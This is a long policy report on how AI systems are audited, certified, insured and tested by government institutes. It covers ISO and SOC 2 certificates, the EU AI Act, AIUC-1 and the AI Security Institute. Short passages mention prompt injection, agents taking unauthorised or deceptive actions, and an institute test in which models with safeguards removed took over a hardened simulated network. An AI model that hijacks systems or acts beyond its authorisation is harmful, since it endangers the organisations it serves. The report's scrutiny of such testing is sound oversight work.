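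The October review of Anthropic would rank near the bottom of this scale, since METR relied on the company's own report. The embedded team has more inside information and less need to take Anthropic's word, which are two features of AAL-2. But METR specialises in loss of control, so its work alone would not give a company-wide view. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, which might fill some of the gaps.

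On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### The White House accord

OpenAI presented those agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US government released on 29 September 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. It had no dates at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed a timetable with the government in December.

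By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, and the timetable has no date for finishing an audit. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything. The companies must also hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Each company will write its own standards, so auditors may end up checking six different sets.

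Desai, the assessment firm's chief executive, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire the consultancy that designed its safety controls, give it two weeks and limit it to reading policies. Another could give a non-profit with no financial ties six months inside the company. Both could report that they had met the commitment. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they begin and to undergo independent quality reviews.

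The accord may still help because it commits six competing companies to the same basic steps, so a company that hires no auditor will stand out. The board committee might also ask for a wider audit than managers would choose. But the companies keep most of the decisions that a paying client makes in any voluntary audit.

### Laws that require frontier audits

Some US states have gone further than the accord. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws that Illinois, California and Virginia passed in 2026. The coalition campaigns for AI legislation, and its staff advised lawmakers in Illinois and California.

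Illinois requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. This rules out what New York employers most often did, which was to buy no audit or keep it private. Developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. But because the law focuses on those risks, a developer could comply fully without anyone examining everyday errors or addiction. If auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, the developer will also have helped decide what they look for.

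California has focused on the auditors. One law asks a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that check AI developers or systems. Another creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Together, the laws could define a qualified auditor, which the White House accord does not do. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license independent verification organisations, and that study could lead to a bill in 2027.

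The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to test the model themselves, to have qualified independent evaluators test it too, and to give outside evaluators free access for further research after release. The code lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Harmful manipulation falls outside the usual work of METR or RAND.

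A signatory can skip the outside evaluation before release if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the work.

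## What does an AI certificate check?

METR and Apollo Research will never work with most of the companies that build or use AI. A small software company that wants an outsider's approval is more likely to buy a certificate. The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023. A certificate shows that an assessor found the company following the standard, but it doesn't show how any particular model behaves.

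### What the company has to do

The hiring software company would work through five steps to qualify:

1. **Draw the boundary.** The company decides which products, offices and activities its "AI management system" covers. It could include its CV-scoring tool and leave out a newer tool that scores video interviews.
2. **Assign responsibility.** Senior managers approve an AI policy and decide who answers for each part of it.
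3. **Assess the risks.** The company lists what could go wrong and decides which risks it can accept. It must also consider how its systems affect individuals and society.
4. **Choose controls.** An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, testing and informing users. The company writes a "statement of applicability", which shows which controls it uses and justifies any it leaves out.
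5. **Run the system.** The company keeps records, audits itself and corrects problems.

The company makes most of the important decisions in these steps. Under the testing control, for example, it must define its tests and the criteria for using them. The standard does not specify the tests or set a maximum gap between the selection rates of men and women.

### What the certifier does

The company then chooses and pays a certifier. The certifier first reads the company's documents to see whether the company is ready, then visits, interviews staff and compares a sample of records with the standard and the company's own procedures. The company must correct any serious failure before it can get a certificate, and someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

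The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter check and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, lists client fees as a potential threat to impartiality. It bars a certifier from advising a client on the system it certifies, which removes the conflict that arises when an assurance provider also sells fixes. The certifier still has an incentive to keep the client happy, because it wants the client to renew in three years.

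### A certified product with an untested fault

Suppose the hiring company has a register of 20 risks. The certifier picks six, and for each one finds a responsible manager, a test with a pass mark, and minutes of the meeting that discussed the result. One of the six is gender bias, and the software passed that test.

None of the 20 risks concerns people who return to work after illness or caring for a relative, because nobody at the company considered this group. The software learned from past hires, few of whom had a career gap. It recommends 60% of suitable applicants without a gap, but only 20% of those with one.

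The certifier has no reason to notice, since it checks records and doesn't run the software on test applications. Checking all 20 risks on the company's list would not have helped either. A good auditor might ask how the company drew up the list and whether it had consulted any applicants, and a poor answer could lead to a finding. Whether the auditor asks depends on their curiosity and knowledge of hiring.

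An employer can learn more by asking for the certificate's exact scope and the statement of applicability. These would show, for example, that the certificate does not cover the video tool, but they would not reveal the fault in the CV-scoring tool.

### Who approves the certifier?

ISO writes standards but does not certify companies, and a firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without anyone's approval. Accreditation is meant to identify competent certifiers. An accreditor such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States reviews a certifier's procedures and staff qualifications, and watches its auditors audit a real client.

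ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers that assess AI management systems. It covers what their auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. Without a rule on time, a certifier could win business by offering a very short audit.

Certifiers pay the accreditors that check them, just as companies pay certifiers. But Britain and each EU country have a single national accreditor, which makes it hard for a certifier to switch to a more lenient one. New York's garages, by contrast, passed more cars when they had competitors nearby. The United States has several accreditors, so American certifiers have more choice.

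An accreditor checks whether the certifier applied the standard properly. It would not find the hiring software's fault, because the certifier in the example did nothing wrong.

### How does a SOC 2 report differ?

American business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created this type of report, and an accounting firm carries out the examination. The examination always covers security, and the client can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

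A customer usually learns more from a Type 2 report than from an ISO certificate, because the report lists each control, the auditor's tests and any failures. But the supplier describes its own system and selects the controls. The hiring company could get a clean report on security, which would help employers judge whether applicants' data is safe, but the auditor would not have checked whether the scores were fair.

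SOC 2 may become more useful for AI if accountants combine it with technical tests. Desai welcomes a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certificate that involves testing AI agents every quarter. She also notes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

### Cheap audits and the Delve allegations

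In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor calls for rules for the profession, partly to protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

A client that only wants to satisfy a customer's questionnaire has little reason to pay for a careful audit. If an auditor charges £1,000 a day, a careful ten-day audit costs £10,000 and a careless three-day one costs £3,000, but either one lets the client put the same claim on its website. Polluting plants in Gujarat also paid less than a proper audit cost, and often got false reports.

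Auditors have also tried to set standards themselves. Participants in a series of workshops in Spain in June 2025 adopted *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025). Its publisher, A-LIGN, is an assessment firm whose head of innovation leads a group that wrote a body of knowledge for AI auditors. Stricter rules could benefit established firms by keeping out cheaper rivals, but they could also benefit customers by making weak audits easier to spot.

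In 2026 an anonymous accuser alleged a much more serious failure at Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports. The accuser, who works for a former or current Delve client, set out the claims as DeepDelver, in *Delve*, a long online post. The post links to a set of leaked reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations include:

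- Somebody generated audit conclusions before the period under examination had ended.
- Reports marked controls as effective although evidence was missing, for example on who had access to systems.
- Delve supplied clients with evidence that it had already filled in.

Delve denies the claims, saying that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It describes the supposedly pre-filled evidence as standard templates. Oliver had not verified the allegations when he wrote *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, but he considered them specific enough to take seriously. He also argued that companies had already turned SOC 2 into a box-ticking exercise.

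The allegations are unproven and concern security reports, not tests of AI models. IANS Research suggests that if they are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing. Delve's reply also raises a question about who the auditor's real customer is, since an audit firm that gets much of its work through a compliance company has a reason to please that company as well as the client named in the report.

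### Why process certificates are still useful

Process certification is easier to repeat than an open search for harms, because certifiers work from the same list of requirements and return every year. Two auditors given a week to look for any possible fault in a chatbot might find quite different things.

A certificate can also be affordable because one audit can cover every product inside the boundary. Testing each product separately costs more, and the results can go out of date when the company changes the model. A rule requiring tests of every new version before release remains useful after such changes.

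Small firms may benefit most from certification. Evaluators who worry about catastrophic risks rarely take an interest in them, and many have never written down who is responsible for their AI, which certification requires. If rejected job applicants complain about hiring software, its certified maker should at least have records of the version it used, the data behind it and the tests it ran. Those records would help an investigator much more than its staff's recollections.

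Small buyers need outside evidence too. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) notes that car manufacturers can demand extensive certification from their suppliers, while start-ups have to accept whatever terms the largest AI companies offer. It argues for independent tests of general-purpose models, which would give buyers better evidence than a process certificate. But for most other products, a process certificate may be the only outside check a small buyer sees.

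### Which systems need an outside check under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company sells a high-risk AI system. The assessment covers the system itself as well as the management process, including requirements on data, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. But the company that makes the system (the "provider") often does the assessment itself. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

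| High-risk system | Who assesses it? | Who chooses any outside assessor? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | The provider | No outside assessor | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow the EU's harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
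| Other biometric systems | A notified body | Usually the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product law | Usually the manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is a private organisation that an EU state designates to assess products. If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator assesses it instead.

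The hiring software company would therefore assess itself. Under the steps reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documents against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. New York requires an independent auditor but demands less of the software. Neither approach guarantees that anyone outside the company will look for the fault affecting people with career gaps.

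The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the self-assessed systems, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### The delay and its exemption

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act is now due to take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026.

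A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The company could therefore launch its hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers without a conformity assessment. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major changes. Since AI products change often, many will probably lose the exemption within a few years, but a regulator will have to decide which changes are significant.

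### What does a notified body examine, and who pays it?

A notified body can look much further into a system than an ISO certifier normally does. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documents, and can get full access to the training and test data where relevant. It must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can ask for access to the model only after other reasonable methods have failed.

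The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. The provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several and choose the most lenient. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars them from consultancy work that might compromise their judgement.

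Article 31 has no rule on fees. The EU's 2008 template for product laws bans paying assessment staff according to the number or results of their assessments, but Article 31 doesn't repeat that ban.

The 2026 changes created an exception to the provider's choice of notified body. The Commission's AI Office now supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body and can remove it for poor work. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

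This resembles part of the Gujarat experiment, in which plants could no longer choose their auditors. It will apply to few systems, because most high-risk uses need no outside assessor and the AI Office is not responsible for most AI in regulated products. Still, it could show whether notified bodies are stricter when the provider cannot replace them.

### The breast-implant scandal

Soder and Oueslati point out that EU law already requires outside assessment of products such as syringes and boilers. They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing to show why companies should not check themselves. But Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, so those two cases also show that outside checks can fail. Medical devices are a closer precedent for the AI Act.

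The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but never inspected the implants or the company's business records. PIP was secretly filling many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after an estimated 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

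TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

The EU tightened the system after the scandal. Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. Experts from the Commission and other countries help assess the notified bodies, which manufacturers still choose and pay.

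Too few notified bodies were ready to handle the work these reforms required, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply.

The AI Act may face the same shortage. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are late in appointing the authorities that approve assessors of AI-enabled devices. As a stopgap, the 2026 changes let qualified notified bodies for medical devices and other products assess AI under their existing approval if they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

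AI in medical devices will still go through the medical-device procedure, including the surprise visits. For biometric systems, Annex VII requires periodic audits, but none of them has to be unannounced. The notified body may retest the system during those audits but doesn't have to. A face-recognition company could therefore change its software after approval, as PIP changed its silicone, and prepare for a visit it knew was coming.

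## What do insurers look at before they cover AI?

An insurer has a more direct reason to look for faults than a notified body, which normally keeps its fee when a product it approved hurts someone, unless a court holds it responsible. The insurer pays out when a harm its policy covers leads to a claim, so before it covers an AI system, it wants to know how likely a claim is and how much one would cost. It has much less interest in harms that would never lead to a claim.

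### What a risk costs the insurer

Every policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. The insurer's average yearly cost for a risk is:

*expected cost* = *chance of the loss in a year × the smaller of the loss and the policy limit*

Suppose an American company sells AI customer-service software and buys an insurance policy with a $10 million limit. Each year, there is a 2% chance that the software leaks customer data, which would cost $5 million, and a 0.01% chance that attackers use it to cause a $10 billion disaster. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

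| | Data leak | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 2% | 0.01% |
| Total loss | $5 million | $10 billion |
| Most the insurer would pay | $5 million | $10 million |
| Expected yearly cost to the insurer | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected yearly cost to society | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Insurer's saving if the chance halves | $50,000 | $500 |

The insurer could sensibly spend up to $50,000 a year on tests that halve the chance of a leak, but only $500 on tests that halve the chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe tests would be worth ten times as much to society as the leak tests.

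### Harms that never reach the insurer

An insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to consider most of the damage a catastrophe would cause. Similarly, according to an essay in Noema, once the damage would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care whether the damage gets any worse.

An insurer pays nothing for harms its policy excludes, however likely they are, and very little for harms spread thinly over many people. If the software overcharges 400,000 customers by $5 each, they lose $2 million in total, but the insurer pays only $2,000 if one in a thousand makes a claim. A group lawsuit could recover much more, but somebody would have to notice the pattern first.

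Victims of other harms have no realistic way to sue. A job applicant may never learn that faulty software rejected them, and some harms aren't illegal. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft report on frontier AI policy in California, warned that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law also makes them liable for it. Tech Policy Press reported that the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

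Insurers can see what people sue over. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal (2026), found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and privacy and similar personal claims 10.2%. Some of these cases are very expensive. S&P Global points to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, signed in September 2025.

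### What does AIUC-1 test?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance and safety checks together. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. One founder, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and another, Rajiv Dattani, was METR's chief operating officer. According to Reinsurance News, AIUC offers liability cover to companies that sell AI agents and to their customers, and says safer systems get better terms. Its policies cover losses of up to $50 million and are backed by established insurers, according to AIUC's description in Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

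The checks follow AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC wrote. Its requirements fall into six areas, which CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* sets out in detail:

| Area | Examples of what the company must do | Outside tests at least every three months? |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | Not specified |
| Security | Run simulated attacks and limit what the agent can do | Not specified |
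| Safety | Prevent offensive, biased or deceptive answers and high-risk advice | Yes |
| Reliability | Prevent invented answers and unauthorised actions | Yes |
| Accountability | Name who handles failures, keep logs and tell users they are dealing with AI | Not specified |
| Society | Implement or document guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse | Not specified |

The certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. In practice the tests go beyond the areas marked "yes". Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) says they also cover data leaks and prompt injection, an attack that hijacks the agent through instructions in the text it reads. One of the accounting firm KPMG's own AI products went through more than 900 technical tests for its AIUC-1 certification (KPMG, 2026).

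The society requirements are the weakest, since a company can meet them by documenting its guardrails. The insurance formula would predict this, because a catastrophe costs an insurer so little on average. But most customer-service agents also have little power to cause a catastrophe, which could explain the weak requirements equally well.

An energy supplier would learn more about the invented chatbot from AIUC-1 than from any of the three reports. The standard calls for safeguards against data leaks, wrong refunds, insults and wrong tariffs, and steering customers to more expensive tariffs would probably count as deception under it. But the chatbot's faults were that it misunderstood customers with weak English, failed to pass emergencies to staff and made it hard to complain. The standard lists none of these, although the company could add them to its own list of risks to test, and the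 user feedback channel that the standard requires might expose some of them. An insurer would have good reason to ask about emergencies, because a gas leak that the chatbot ignored could lead to a large injury claim, but less reason to ask about weak English or complaints.

### Who checks AIUC?

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to do the audits. AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the company fix them and then test the system. The auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

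In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor, as under other client-pays arrangements, and also chooses which agent to certify. AIUC-1 does not define "agent". ISO rules bar a certifier from advising a client on the system it certifies, but AIUC helps clients make fixes and then tests them.

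AIUC's founders reply that AIUC has a reason to be strict because it would share in any losses on the agents it certifies. This sets it apart from an ordinary certifier, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If the insurers behind its policies pay most of the claims, they would have a stronger reason than AIUC to check the quality of the tests, since AIUC could still earn money from each new certificate.

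AIUC-1 gained a more established backer in October 2026, when the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, joined AIUC in launching the combined assurance for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Desai, who welcomed the offering, runs Schellman, which stands to gain work from it. The partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Such a review suits a company buying an agent, but harm to the public matters in it mainly when that harm could become a cost for the business.

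### Specialist cover and its price

Armilla, another specialist, sells liability insurance to companies that use AI and performance warranties to companies that sell it. A warranty needs a measurable promise, such as a minimum accuracy, so the insurer has a reason to test accuracy closely. Trout also lists Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups in this market. *Gallagher Re*, an article about a report by the reinsurance broker of that name, says stand-alone AI policies target poor performance, invented answers and liability to third parties.

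Insurers would ideally charge less for a well-tested system. In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, an article for Armilla, Wahl (2026) calls this the right long-term model but accepts that the tools for measuring AI risk are still maturing. Partnership on AI likewise concludes that insurance is not a ready-made way to get more companies to buy assurance, because insurance and assurance need the same groundwork.

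An insurer that cannot measure a company's precautions can still set a price based on the company's size, its industry and how widely it deploys AI. Trout argues that these crude prices would help, because a company that increased its activity would pay more. But they give a company no reason to pay for a careful audit, since companies that match on these measures would pay the same premium whether or not they tested anything.

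### Insurers that would rather not cover AI

Many general business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by accident. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to remove it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. The definition of generative AI covers a system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A chatbot clearly fits, but software that scores job applicants is harder to classify. As of July 2026, no leading court case had settled how to read the exclusions.

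The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. It applies to almost any use of AI, and even to a company's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A company would gain nothing under a policy with that exclusion by having its AI audited.

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damages from general liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which draws on reporting by The Information, says that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests and that some exclusions took effect as early as January. Insurers with permission may not use the exclusions, however. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to apply its own, according to aicentral's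 *The coverage gap*. In July, Insurance Journal found that neither a lawyer who follows the exclusions nor an executive who helped write the standard ones at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, knew how many insurers had adopted them.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because AI claims could all arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year and will usually pay between $50 million and $150 million. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in one year out of 50. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs enough capital to pay $5 billion in a single year.

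Joe Lam, the Verisk executive, argues that exclusions let insurers cover a company's other risks when they might otherwise refuse to cover it at all. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that the withdrawal will discourage companies from using AI. Exclusions could increase or reduce checking. A company that loses its AI cover has to pay for its own AI failures, which gives it a reason to test more or to buy specialist cover from an insurer that asks for tests. But it may not read the new wording until it has a claim.

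### Has insurance made other technologies safer?

Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI could follow a familiar pattern, noting that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. The American product testing organisation UL grew out of insurers' worries about electrical appliances. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured.

Trout, who works at AIUC but finished the underlying research before joining and without its funding, adds figures from workplace and car insurance. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, which contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the century. Better roads, seat belts and emergency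 medicine also helped, so these figures don't show how much the insurers achieved.

By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000. With 100 reactors, that would mean one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. The insurers were much closer. Insurers also inspect plants and rate their safety, but they work alongside a powerful public regulator, which an AI insurer would not have in most countries.

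Supporters also point to incentives. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that government regulators rarely know more than other bodies about the behaviour they regulate and aren't paid according to their results. Insurers, by contrast, lose money when they misjudge a risk.

Legal scholars who doubt this case reply that insurance first weakens a company's reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a safeguard costs $30,000 a year and halves the chance of the data leak. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the company an average of $50,000 a year, so the company buys it. Under a policy with a fixed premium, the insurer bears the loss, so the company skips the safeguard and keeps the $30,000. The insurer may then insist on the safeguard, but this only restores the care the company would have taken without insurance.

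Trout accepts the danger of moral hazard but argues that insurance can reduce harm where companies had too little reason to be careful. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours, which matters more to an insurer that covers the whole street than to one homeowner. The $10 billion catastrophe is similar. If the software company is worth only $2 million, it can lose no more than that, so its average loss from the risk is $200 a year. Its insurer's average loss is $1,000 a year, which is five times as much but still a thousandth of society's.

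Trout thinks insurers could help most with catastrophic risks, because they would have to model those risks and monitor their clients closely. Covering such risks would require far higher policy limits, and Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance for much smaller losses. AI companies could provide the coverage through an insurer they jointly own, but nothing on that scale exists yet.

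### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because software also changes quickly and insurers had little past data. The early record of cyber insurance was poor. Insurers relied on long annual questionnaires that clients filled in about their own security. After an attack, some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, in case they became evidence of negligence. This could reduce the cost of claims while leaving the client less able to prevent the next attack. An AI insurer might similarly prefer that a company have no written audit of its hiring software.

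Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that liability insurers will set prices that encourage AI companies to reduce safety risks. But cyber insurers have improved, and many now scan clients' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. Trout partly credits laws that require companies to disclose breaches, which made incidents harder to hide and more worthwhile to prevent.

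An insurer can have money at stake and still not understand what it covers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complicated mortgage investments that they could not properly assess, and their guarantees made those investments more attractive to buyers, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*. Some of those insurers later needed government bailouts.

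## What do government testing institutes choose to test?

An insurer has little reason to study disaster losses above its policy limit. A government can fund that work, and its testers don't depend on developers for fees or repeat business. However, politicians set a public institute's budget, appoint its leaders and can decide what it publishes. In Britain and the United States, politicians have steered these institutes towards national security and away from harms such as discrimination.

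### Britain drops bias from the list

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

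There is a reasonable case for this decision. Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection, and a commercial auditor can compare selection rates for men and women. Far fewer organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, partly because that work can involve secret information. But if the hiring software company built its scoring tool on a frontier model, the institute might spend weeks testing that model without comparing how it rates men and women.

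The institute's work on cyberattacks shows how deeply it can examine a subject it chooses. On 1 December 2026 it reported on tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated company network, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without help in every run they completed, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. In April, a model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time.

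The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders, and it disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra starting access. These conditions make the attack easier than a real one. They also suit a test of what a malicious user could do with a model, and a developer that paid for such a test might not want the results published.

The institute still studies some social harms. Its researchers took part in a study of political persuasion by chatbots with nearly 77,000 participants, and in 2025 it reported that about a third of people in a British survey had used AI for emotional support. The 2025 announcement therefore narrowed the institute's work less than the new name suggests, although it ruled out a focus on discrimination, the harm that New York's law addresses.

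### Three names for the American centre

The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "for far too long, censorship and regulations have been used" in the name of national security, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). A NIST staff presentation (2025) described CAISI as industry's main contact in the government.

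By October 2026 the US testing institute had been renamed for the second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its mandate, according to NIST's page of the same name, is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also assess rival countries' AI for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

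That last duty can conflict with the others, because staff who find a serious fault in an American model may strengthen the case for the foreign rules that their centre has to oppose. No evidence shows that this has changed a test result, but a private auditor with a similar duty to promote its client would not count as independent by most standards.

### What the centre gets to see

Developers give the centre access by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and later renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

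Developers often give the institutes versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. Few private assessors could offer this combination, and a developer is probably more willing to discuss weapons with a government than with a consultancy.

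But the agreements are voluntary, and in 2024 they covered only two companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those first agreements did not require the government to tell the public about its testing. An employer that buys software built on one of these models therefore cannot find out whether the centre tested it, or what the results were.

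### The June 2026 order

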